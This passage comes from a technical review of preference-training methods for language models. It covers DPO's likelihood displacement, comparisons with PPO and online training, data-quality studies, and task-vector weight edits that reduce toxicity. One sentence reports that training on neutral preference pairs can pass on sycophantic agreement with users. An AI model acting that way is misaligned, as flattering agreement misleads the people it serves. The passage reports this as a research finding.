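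*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing after far fewer passes. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences between summaries for four passes. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. The DPO-trained model's win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. A DPO baseline trained for too long can therefore be worse than the starting model.

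Pipano and colleagues also found a gap in the usual justification for DPO. The DPO loss can also be derived from a second objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the preference data. Suppose some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in it, which is very likely with only two responses per prompt. The best policy for the second objective then gives every response in the data at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. Minimising the DPO loss can therefore lead to the RLHF optimum but does not guarantee it.

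### Remedies for displacement

The simplest remedy adds an SFT loss on the preferred response, multiplied by a coefficient. With a typical coefficient of 1 and β = 0.1, the SFT term pushes up the preferred response's probability at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does, and its share of the push grows as the DPO weight shrinks. In a small experiment by Cho and colleagues, this drove the preferred responses' probability towards 100% and took the policy far from the reference model. A second method, DPO-Positive (DPOP), adds a penalty only when the preferred response is less likely under the policy than under the reference model.

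Their own proposal, Bounded DPO (BDPO), replaces the policy's probability for the dispreferred response with a mixture:

λ · π(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l|x).

With λ = 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so pushing the dispreferred response towards zero soon does little to reduce the loss. BDPO's loss would be 0.57 in the table's second row and 0.82 in the third, where it would be higher than before training. The researchers prove that, for a single pair, the preferred response keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability as long as the loss never rises.

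They compared the methods on IFEval, a test of precise instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5 billion weights | IFEval, 7 billion weights | GSM8K, 0.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO scored highest each time, but by small margins. IFEval has only 541 instructions and each method had one run, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Plain DPO also improved on the SFT model's score of 23.03 at the smaller size, so displacement does not always prevent improvement.

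Pipano and colleagues' alternative, SquaredPO, effectively increases β for a response as its probability falls. Its advantage was robustness to long training, as its win rate stayed at about 51% through all four passes. After one pass, DPO was slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two were nearly equal on AlpacaEval 2.0. SFT terms also remain in use. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding one largely suppressed the decline in the probability of preferred responses.

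### The original experiments against PPO

The first evidence for DPO came from models with at most 6 billion weights. In a controlled test, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2-large complete film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

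DPO and PPO were compared on summarising Reddit posts, both starting from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. GPT-4 judged their summaries against ones written by people. At sampling temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO won 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of token more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untuned model, while DPO's fell less. On news articles, which neither method had used for training, DPO won 36% and PPO won 26%.

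People comparing Reddit summaries from the two methods preferred DPO's 58% of the time. When GPT-4 judged the same comparison, the winner depended on the prompt. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when asked simply which summary covered the important points better.

The dialogue experiment lacked a working PPO baseline. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature with which it beat the base model, Pythia-2.8B. Instead they used best-of-n sampling, with 128 responses per prompt, as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or beat this method, which requires far more computation. It was also the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred responses in the dataset. These results showed that a much simpler method could compete with the PPO implementations of 2023, on small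 models and with little tuning of β.

### How much the preferred response's quality matters

DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, so its results depend on how the pairs were built. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the preferred and rejected responses separately. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, collected five responses to each, and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. Then they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with SFT but no preference training, and averaged three runs for each result.

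The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. When the dispreferred response was always the worst one, improving the preferred response from low to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Varying the dispreferred response while always preferring the best one only moved the win rate between 33.6% and 36.5%.

In those tests, a better preferred response also meant a wider gap between it and the rejected response. Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gaps were roughly equal, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses were identical.

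They also tested DPO on pairs whose dispreferred responses were generated by the policy itself as it trained. Their theory predicts that, for small β, DPO on such pairs is close to SFT on the preferred responses with a KL penalty. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for SFT. On a smaller dataset, it was 19.0% for DPO and 18.7% for SFT. If the preferred responses are excellent, training on them alone may give most of DPO's benefit.

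### Delta Learning

The opposite case is a dataset whose preferred responses are worse than what the model already writes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that the difference in quality between two weak responses can be enough to improve a stronger model. They removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, then trained that model on the rest. SFT on the preferred responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5.

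A simpler experiment measured quality by the number of bold section headings in a response. Without further training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81.1, because the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The average was 1.1 when the pairs preferred two headings over three, and 6.1 when both responses had three. The three-over-two pairs had taught the model to write more headings rather than exactly three, and it wrote far more than any example contained.

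Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to a full training recipe, Tülu 3. Its developers had collected responses from 22 models, many of them large, and used GPT-4o to choose between the responses. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred response from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights and every dispreferred one from the 1.5-billion-weight version. Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks before DPO, 63.4 after DPO on these pairs, and 63.0 after DPO on the original data. When the preferred responses came from the 1.5-billion-weight model, which itself averaged only 45.8, DPO still raised the average to 59.3.

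Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred response mattered only until it roughly matched that of the model being trained. Training did harm in two pairings, where the 72-billion-weight model's responses were preferred over those of the 32-billion or the 14-billion one. In both, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fell during training. The researchers suspect that DPO was making the model less likely to produce preferred and rejected responses alike, though both were better than its own, which would be a harmful form of displacement.

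Geng and colleagues explain why weak pairs can work by proving a result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. A stronger teacher labels the preferred side and a weaker teacher the dispreferred side, and training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' normalised weights. Even if both teachers are poor, the stronger one's weights are closer to the ideal, so the difference points partly towards the ideal. When there are many dimensions, the teachers' other errors are mostly unrelated to the student's. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The update has the same form as a two-sided edit, but the proof does not extend to large nonlinear networks.

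Later work supports the basic finding. *Olmo 3* reports that SFT on responses from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model made the model being trained worse on every task measured, whereas DPO that preferred those responses over ones from a 0.6-billion-weight model brought strong gains in mathematics and code. DPO also gave a better starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model on pairs from two weak models and got results similar to those from pairs written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 and checked for correct answers. Preferring wrong solutions over right ones still raised mathematics scores slightly above the starting 71.1%. Preferring right over wrong was the best of four label combinations but reached only 73.0%, so most of the gain came from something other than the final answer.

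### Where the two studies pull apart

Both studies trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO, but Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred response matters most, while Geng and colleagues conclude that the quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses can be enough to improve the model. Part of the conflict is about the range of qualities and gaps tested. If Pan's poorer preferred responses were below the starting model's level, Geng's results also imply that improving them would help. If Pan's smallest gaps were already past the point where gains level off, widening them should do little. Neither possibility is easy to check because the studies scored quality on different scales.

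The choice of benchmark explains some of the rest. Pan's gains of 7.1 to 8.7 points are on AlpacaEval. In the same comparisons, improving the preferred responses added only 0.7 to 2.8 points on GSM8K and 1.4 to 3.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Geng's headline figure averages 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code. But the choice of benchmark can't explain everything, because training on Geng's weak pairs also raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 12.2 to 36.1, about as high as the score from Pan's best data.

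The real disagreement is over whether a model can surpass its preferred examples. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect responses much better than those. Yet their own formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss allows it:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β),

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of preferred and dispreferred responses. Suppose 60% of preferred responses, 40% of dispreferred ones and 50% of the reference model's have some good feature, and nothing else differs. With β = 1, the optimal policy shows the feature 69% of the time. With β = 0.1 it does so more than 99.9% of the time, far more often than the preferred responses do. Geng's model with 81 headings went past its examples in the same way. In logarithms, the formula adds 1/β times a difference between two distributions to the reference model. That is the pattern of a two-sided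 edit, with log-probabilities in place of weights and 1/β in place of α.

Pan also proves that DPO leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response never appears in the data. Real networks do not behave like this, because all responses depend on the same weights, so training on some responses changes the probabilities of others. In Razin's experiment, "Yes" gained probability without being in the pair. This effect causes displacement, but it also allows a model to improve beyond its examples.

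Extrapolation amplifies any consistent difference between the two sides, whether or not it concerns quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this is a particular problem when one model writes all the preferred responses and another all the dispreferred ones. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p of one model's responses and q of the other's, a classifier that sees only this feature can pick the preferred response with accuracy

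1/2 + |p − q| / 2.

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and another in 30%, a classifier that looks only at bullet points can tell which model wrote a response 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs does not help. In one dataset, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model gave a longer response than the 0.6-billion-weight version in 82% of pairs. For one pair of models, a classifier that used only formatting separated the two models' responses perfectly.

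Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on the same prompts with two kinds of preference pairs. Pairs drawn from many models' responses and ranked by a language model raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The policy learned to tell the responses in the fixed pairs apart much more accurately during training, but it didn't get better at the tasks. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of four trained models, but the results were well short of those from the judged data. Most of the trained models were smaller or older than Geng's, so these results limit the hypothesis rather than refute it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a related side effect: training on pairs about neutral subjects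 can pass on a tendency to agree with the user.

These shortcuts also affect weight editing. If a researcher trains θ− on the same pairs with the labels swapped, a stylistic habit that distinguishes the preferred responses pushes the two copies in opposite directions. Subtracting θ− from θ+ then reinforces the habit instead of cancelling it.

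## How DPO and RLHF compare with each other

Small experiments in 2023 favoured DPO over RLHF with PPO. Larger comparisons in 2024 mostly favoured PPO, by a small margin on general benchmarks and a wide one on code. Much of PPO's lead seems to come from training online, on responses the current policy has just generated, whereas standard DPO trains offline on a fixed set of responses. DPO performs about as well as reinforcement learning when it is also run online.

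### DPO against PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO with PPO-based RLHF on dialogue and programming. For dialogue, they trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 comparisons between assistant responses. A reward model not used in training scored the SFT model at 0.532, DPO at 0.611 and PPO at 0.718. GPT-4 compared the DPO and PPO models' answers to 100 prompts, preferring PPO's on 42 and DPO's on 30, with ties on the rest. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Human judges preferred PPO's answers 45% of the time and DPO's 29%.

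The programming results were more one-sided. The researchers used Code Llama models and mostly tested an iterative form of DPO, which trains on programs the model itself wrote. The figures are the percentage of problems solved. APPS allowed five attempts per problem, and CodeContests allowed ten submissions, filtered from 1,000 attempts.

| Test | Weights | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
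| APPS, introductory | 7 billion | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| APPS, introductory | 13 billion | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| APPS, introductory | 34 billion | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| CodeContests | 34 billion | 15.2 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

Offline DPO solved no CodeContests problems because the trained model wrote meaningless code snippets. However, neither programming test involved human preferences. PPO received a reward of 10 when a program passed every test case and 0 otherwise, which is closer to RLVR than to RLHF. The dialogue result is therefore the better guide for methods that edit weights using preference pairs.

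Xu and colleagues also tuned PPO more thoroughly than DPO. They improved PPO by rescaling the advantages within each batch, using larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy. They also chose PPO's best checkpoint on validation data. For DPO, they kept one learning rate and varied the batch size and, in a side experiment, β. Their DPO may have been well short of its best, given how much the learning rate mattered in Mahadik and colleagues' grid. The improvements to PPO mattered mainly for code. Without them, the largest model solved only 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT model's share. On dialogue, PPO scored 0.706 without them, still well above DPO.

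Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods more evenly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-weight SFT model, and gave both methods the same labelled pairs from each of five datasets. For DPO they tried three values of β and three learning rates in pilot runs, and for PPO four KL coefficients and several batch sizes. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the SFT model averaged 56.8.

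| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO in every comparison, by an average of 0.7 points, a statistically significant but small difference. In another experiment, the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback scored 61.7 rather than 62.2, so half a point may be noise. Changing the dataset moved DPO's score by up to 6.3 points, far more than changing the algorithm did.

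The average also hides differences between skills. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead on safety came almost entirely from training on the Chatbot Arena data, which lowered DPO's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO's to 79.4. A weight edit could therefore seem to beat either baseline if the benchmarks happened to suit it.

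### Online against offline training

These comparisons can't show the effect of sampling alone, because PPO and DPO differ in too many other ways. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) therefore used the same loss for online and offline training. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of always widening it. The offline runs used a fixed dataset, while the online runs used pairs sampled from the current policy and labelled by a preference model trained on that dataset.

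As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" model stood in for people. It had 11 billion weights, while most policies had 770 million. On all four datasets, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and it also reached a higher best win rate. The best win rate matters more, since two methods with equal KL divergence have not necessarily optimised equally hard. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for general chat and harmlessness. Uneven tuning cannot easily explain online training's advantage, because the researchers tried a range of settings offline but only one configuration online.

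In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison using DPO itself and a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a value model. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from its own. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their advantages are −2, −1, 0 and 3.

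The researchers also tried semi-online DPO, which falls between offline and online DPO. The copy of the model that writes responses receives the policy's latest weights only every so many steps. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where an existing reward model scored the responses. GPT-4 models judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks.

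| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The offline pairs also came from the starting model, and the same scorer ranked them, so the gap between offline and online DPO mostly reflects how out of date the offline responses were. Online DPO and GRPO were close on mathematics, and each did better on one of the two chat benchmarks. DPO can therefore gain a large part of the advantage PPO showed in the 2024 results if it trains on fresh responses. The responses didn't need to be perfectly fresh on mathematics, because updating the copy of the model that generated them worked as well every 100 steps as at every step, but the 100-step interval was unstable on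 chat.

The online DPO model trained only on chat prompts improved at chat, but its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both chat and math prompts raised that score to 57.3 and kept the chat gains. The reward model also favoured long answers, so the researchers chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted score. An online baseline may therefore score very well on AlpacaEval and still be worse for other uses.

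*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) reports a similar gap outside language. The researchers used DPO to improve predictions of one protein's structure, with a limit on how many predictions they could score. Online and offline DPO performed about equally with 100 scored predictions. With 1,000, online DPO reached a structural similarity of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57.

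*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that responses from other models sometimes work better than online data, depending on how far the policy's preference training has progressed. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes an offline alternative to DPO and argues that a better offline loss might close the gap in some settings. This is possible, though Li's results for DPO variants are not encouraging.

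### Why online training helps

In theory, RLHF should not outperform DPO. A reward model trained on preference pairs contains no information that the pairs lack, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. Both methods fit a reward to the recorded preferences, but RLHF searches over reward models and DPO over the implicit rewards of policies. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two methods reach the same policy if the two sets of possible rewards are the same and both searches are exact. Any lasting advantage for RLHF must therefore come from the failure of one of these conditions in practice.

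Xu and colleagues argue that DPO allows solutions that PPO avoids. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of 0, and the only preference pair favours the first response over the second. Any policy that never writes the second response minimises the DPO loss, even one that writes the third 90% of the time. PPO cannot learn a policy that writes the third response because the KL penalty would be infinite.

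The example depends on that probability being exactly zero, but real language models give every response some probability. PPO could then also come to favour the third response if the reward model badly overrated it. However, PPO would sample that response as it became more common and apply the KL penalty to it, whereas offline DPO computes nothing for responses outside its preference pairs. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response absent from the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

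Online training covers a wider range of responses than offline training, which might explain its whole advantage. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run and training a new policy on them offline. In their original order, the pairs reproduced the online run's results, and light shuffling did no harm. In random order, they did little better than ordinary offline data on most datasets, although they nearly matched the online run on general chat. The advantage came mostly from using responses generated by a policy close to the one being trained, which fits the semi-online results.

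Better responses did not solve the problem either. When Tang and colleagues took both responses in each pair from the strong policy at the end of an online run, offline training barely improved on the SFT model. Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of preferred responses matters most, but high quality may help less when the responses are far from what the policy would write. However, Tang's models were much smaller than Pan's.

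**Distance from the starting model.** Xu and colleagues found the same weakness on Dai and colleagues' safety data. When DPO started from a model trained on unrelated instructions, 55.4% of the resulting model's responses were safe. Adding SFT on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached over 99% from either starting point. On APPS, DPO averaged 0.24% from the pre-trained model and 12.8% from the SFT model, while PPO rose only from 13.8% to 15.1%. A DPO baseline that skips SFT on similar text may therefore be very weak.

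Generating new responses also helped. After four rounds of iterative DPO, 99.9% of responses were safe, though they were much less helpful than PPO's. New responses may also reduce likelihood displacement. In Tang's experiments, offline training lowered the probability of the original dataset's preferred responses the most. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in the probability of preferred responses in their online and semi-online mathematics runs, and adding an SFT term did not help.

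**Quality of the reward model.** If PPO wins because of its reward model, a better reward model should increase its lead. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-weight reward model with one of 70 billion. When each reward model was used to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, the gain over SFT rose from 5.8 to 10.3 points. But after PPO training, the average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because GSM8K rose from 53 to 58. The quality of the reward model can matter for a particular skill but explains little of PPO's overall lead.

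Swamy and colleagues suggest that a reward model helps because recognising a good summary may be easier than writing one. A simple rule for judging summaries would then be easier to learn from limited data than a complete way of writing them, and reinforcement learning would only have to search among policies that do well under such a rule. Their experiments on summarisation gave evidence against several rival explanations, including better regularisation and a computational benefit from sampling. Tang's results partly fit this account. Preference models judged pairs more accurately than offline policies of the same size, but the offline policies that judged more accurately did not tend to write better. The account is plausible, but the direct tests used only one task and one family of small models.

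Tuning explains the size of some gaps between the methods better than it explains which method wins. It favoured PPO in Xu's study and offline training in Tang's, but the online method did better in both. Tuning can still change a single method's results by more than the gap between methods, as when PPO rose from 18.0% to 44.4% on APPS. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) lists sensitivity to tuning among PPO's main drawbacks, but DPO is sensitive to it too.

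### Memory, sampling and training time

A network in training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight to store its weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen one needs about 2. The table applies these figures to networks with 7 billion weights and excludes the memory used to process text.

| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Samples during training | Approximate memory |
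|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | Yes | 252 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | Yes | 140 GB |
| Online DPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | Yes | 140 GB |
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference model | No | 126 GB |

Most of the saving comes from dropping the value model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes another method that does this, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO compares each response's score with the average score of the others, so the response that scored 6 in the earlier example would have an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4. Offline DPO can save a little more, because developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once before training and then unload that model.

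PPO takes longer than DPO mainly because it generates responses during training, which took more than 95% of its training time in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. For a model with 13 billion weights and about 60,000 preference pairs, DPO took 9 hours, while PPO took three days plus about 10 hours for the reward model. Generating responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 cut PPO's training from 60 hours to 12, but the responses were then slightly out of date. The average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0, and training still took longer than with DPO.

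Online DPO also has to sample responses, but only two per prompt in each update. In the semi-online form, separate machines can generate responses while the policy trains. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 for generation. Pan and colleagues describe a compromise that needs less compute, in which developers generate one batch of responses from the policy before training and mix them with existing pairs.

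If training each copy in a two-sided edit took as long as one of Ivison's DPO runs, the pair would take about 18 hours, twice DPO's time but less than a quarter of PPO's. A weight edit that performed as well as PPO would be useful for the time saved alone, but one that only matched DPO would need another advantage, such as a strength that users can adjust afterwards.

### Settings to report

Naming the algorithm leaves most of a baseline unspecified. The main settings in the two 2024 comparisons of DPO and PPO were far apart:

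| Setting | DPO, Xu | DPO, Ivison | PPO, Xu | PPO, Ivison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| β | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Xu's figures are for dialogue, and Ivison's β for PPO is for the smaller reward model. For a DPO baseline, researchers should report these values, the batch size, the ranges they searched and the number of runs. They should also state which model wrote the responses and whether the starting model had SFT on similar text.

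An RLHF baseline needs more detail: the reward model's size, training data and accuracy on held-out pairs, the clipping range, the number of responses per prompt, how out of date those responses could become, and the prompts themselves. When Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts to PPO training on a Llama 3 model, the model's average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below DPO's 64.1. The reward model in those runs had 70 billion weights and the policy had 8 billion. A comparison with a weight edit would be fairer if the reward model were the same size as the policy and trained on the same pairs.

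The rule for choosing a checkpoint can determine the result of a comparison. In one of Ivison's PPO runs, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score kept rising for three passes over the prompts, while the GSM8K score peaked after one pass and the IFEval score after half a pass. Researchers should choose the checkpoint for every method by the same rule, using data that isn't in the final test.

Offline DPO is the closest baseline for a weight edit that learns from fixed pairs, provided it trains on the same pairs. Online DPO, with a reward model trained on those pairs, is a harder test that needs no new human labels. For each method, the report should include the training hours and the number of configurations tried, counting each value of α as a separate configuration of the edit.

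## Editing weights with one trained model: subtraction and extrapolation

The simplest weight edits need only one trained copy of a model. Researchers can train the copy towards behaviour they don't want, then move the original weights in the opposite direction. The best-known example is a 2022 experiment on toxic text, which had no preference-trained baseline. Researchers can also train the copy towards behaviour they want, then move its weights further in the same direction. The best-known example of this is ExPO, a 2024 method that starts from a model already trained with DPO or RLHF.

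### Subtracting toxicity from GPT-2

To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first made a copy of it more toxic. They fine-tuned the copy on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8 out of 1, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights:

θ0 − α(θ− − θ0).

Each model then generated 1,000 continuations of a prefix chosen to encourage toxic text, and a classifier counted the toxic ones. To check for wider damage, the researchers measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

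| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so it makes the toxic comments less likely without making anything else more likely. It removed the toxicity only by making the model unusable. The random vector had no effect, so the edit's direction mattered, not just its size.

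The drop from 48 toxic outputs to 8 is too large to be due to chance. The advantage over fine-tuning on non-toxic comments is less certain, since a gap as wide as 8 against 18 would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The perplexity of 16.9 partly reflects how the researchers chose α. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the largest that raised perplexity by no more than 0.5.

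The baselines in the table had no such adjustment. In separate tests on image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues scaled back gradient ascent by mixing the resulting weights with the original ones. This gave a better trade-off than subtraction between forgetting the target task and keeping other abilities. Gradient ascent's very high perplexity in the table therefore exaggerates subtraction's advantage.

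Subtraction was also less effective on smaller models. It reduced toxic outputs from 4.3% to 1.8% for GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% for GPT-2 Small.

The experiment did not use DPO or RLHF as a baseline. DPO did not exist until the following year, and it needs preference pairs, whereas this dataset consisted of single comments with scores. RLHF was available, and a toxicity classifier could have served as the reward model. The experiment is evidence that subtraction can compete with SFT on good examples, but it doesn't show how subtraction compares with preference training.

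### Why plain subtraction did worse on Llama-2

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) tried the same subtraction on Llama-2-7B in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*. They measured toxicity on the ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts benchmarks, where lower scores are better. They also averaged the scores on four control tests of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and question answering.

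| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole toxic vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Only its unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

Damirchi and colleagues conclude that plain subtraction does not reduce toxicity effectively, which is true on ToxiGen but not on RealToxicityPrompts, where the score fell by two thirds. Damage to other abilities is the more consistent problem, as the reasoning test score fell from 39.0 to 30.1.

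They blame the part of the toxic vector that is unrelated to toxicity. A model fine-tuned on toxic comments also learns things that any fine-tuned model might learn, such as how to write short, informal English, and subtraction removes those as well. The two-weight model from the first section shows the effect. Its starting weights were 1.0 and 2.0, and the copy trained towards dispreferred outputs had 0.8 and 2.2. Subtracting that copy's change with α = 1 gives 1.2 and 1.8. But the copy trained towards preferred outputs had also raised the second weight to 2.2, so lowering it to 1.8 reverses a change that was useful in both kinds of training.

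The remedy is to split the toxic vector into a shared part and a unique part, then subtract only the unique part. For each weight matrix in the model, the task vector is a matrix, W, which can change the layer's output only in certain directions. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, gives those directions as the columns of a matrix U. The product P = UUᵀ is then a projection that keeps the part of any vector lying along those directions and removes the rest.

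To find what two task vectors share, the researchers multiply their projections. Suppose the toxic vector can change a layer's output along the x and y axes, and another task vector can change it along y and z. Applying both projections removes x and z and leaves y unchanged, so y is shared. In real models the directions never line up exactly. The researchers therefore count a direction as shared if it keeps more than 0.85 of its length under the combined projection, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 23 degrees between the two sets of directions. Projecting W onto the shared directions gives the shared part, and the rest is unique:

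W_unique = W − P_shared W.

The method works only if there are directions in which W cannot change the output. If W is square and has full rank, there are none, so the whole toxic vector would count as shared with W.

The other task vectors came from public versions of Llama-2 fine-tuned on subjects such as physics, clinical notes and the Roman Empire. A larger and more varied collection worked better. With only two chat models for comparison, the control scores fell fastest as α increased.

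Ilharco and colleagues' image experiments suggest a second reason for the weak ToxiGen result. In those experiments, subtraction worked worst when fine-tuning had improved the model only slightly, because a small gain gives a less clear direction to reverse. Llama-2 already scored 79.1 on ToxiGen, so fine-tuning it on toxic text may have added little. This can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting the unique part of the same vector lowered the score to 32.1.

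Training settings may also have contributed. Damirchi and colleagues trained small adapter matrices for up to 15 passes over the data with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, 20 times the rate Ilharco and colleagues used for GPT-2. Adapters usually need higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, but Ilharco and colleagues found that high rates hurt task arithmetic more than they hurt the fine-tuned models.

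The decomposed edit performed about as well as Model Surgery, which changes selected rows of the weight matrices. Again, the comparison had no DPO or RLHF baseline. One of the other task vectors came from Meta's chat version of Llama-2, which was trained with RLHF, but the comparison did not include that model. A two-sided edit is another way to remove the shared part.

### ExPO and the first-order argument

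ExPO, short for model extrapolation, works in the opposite direction. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, take an SFT model θ0 and the model θ+ that DPO or RLHF produced from it, and move further along the same line:

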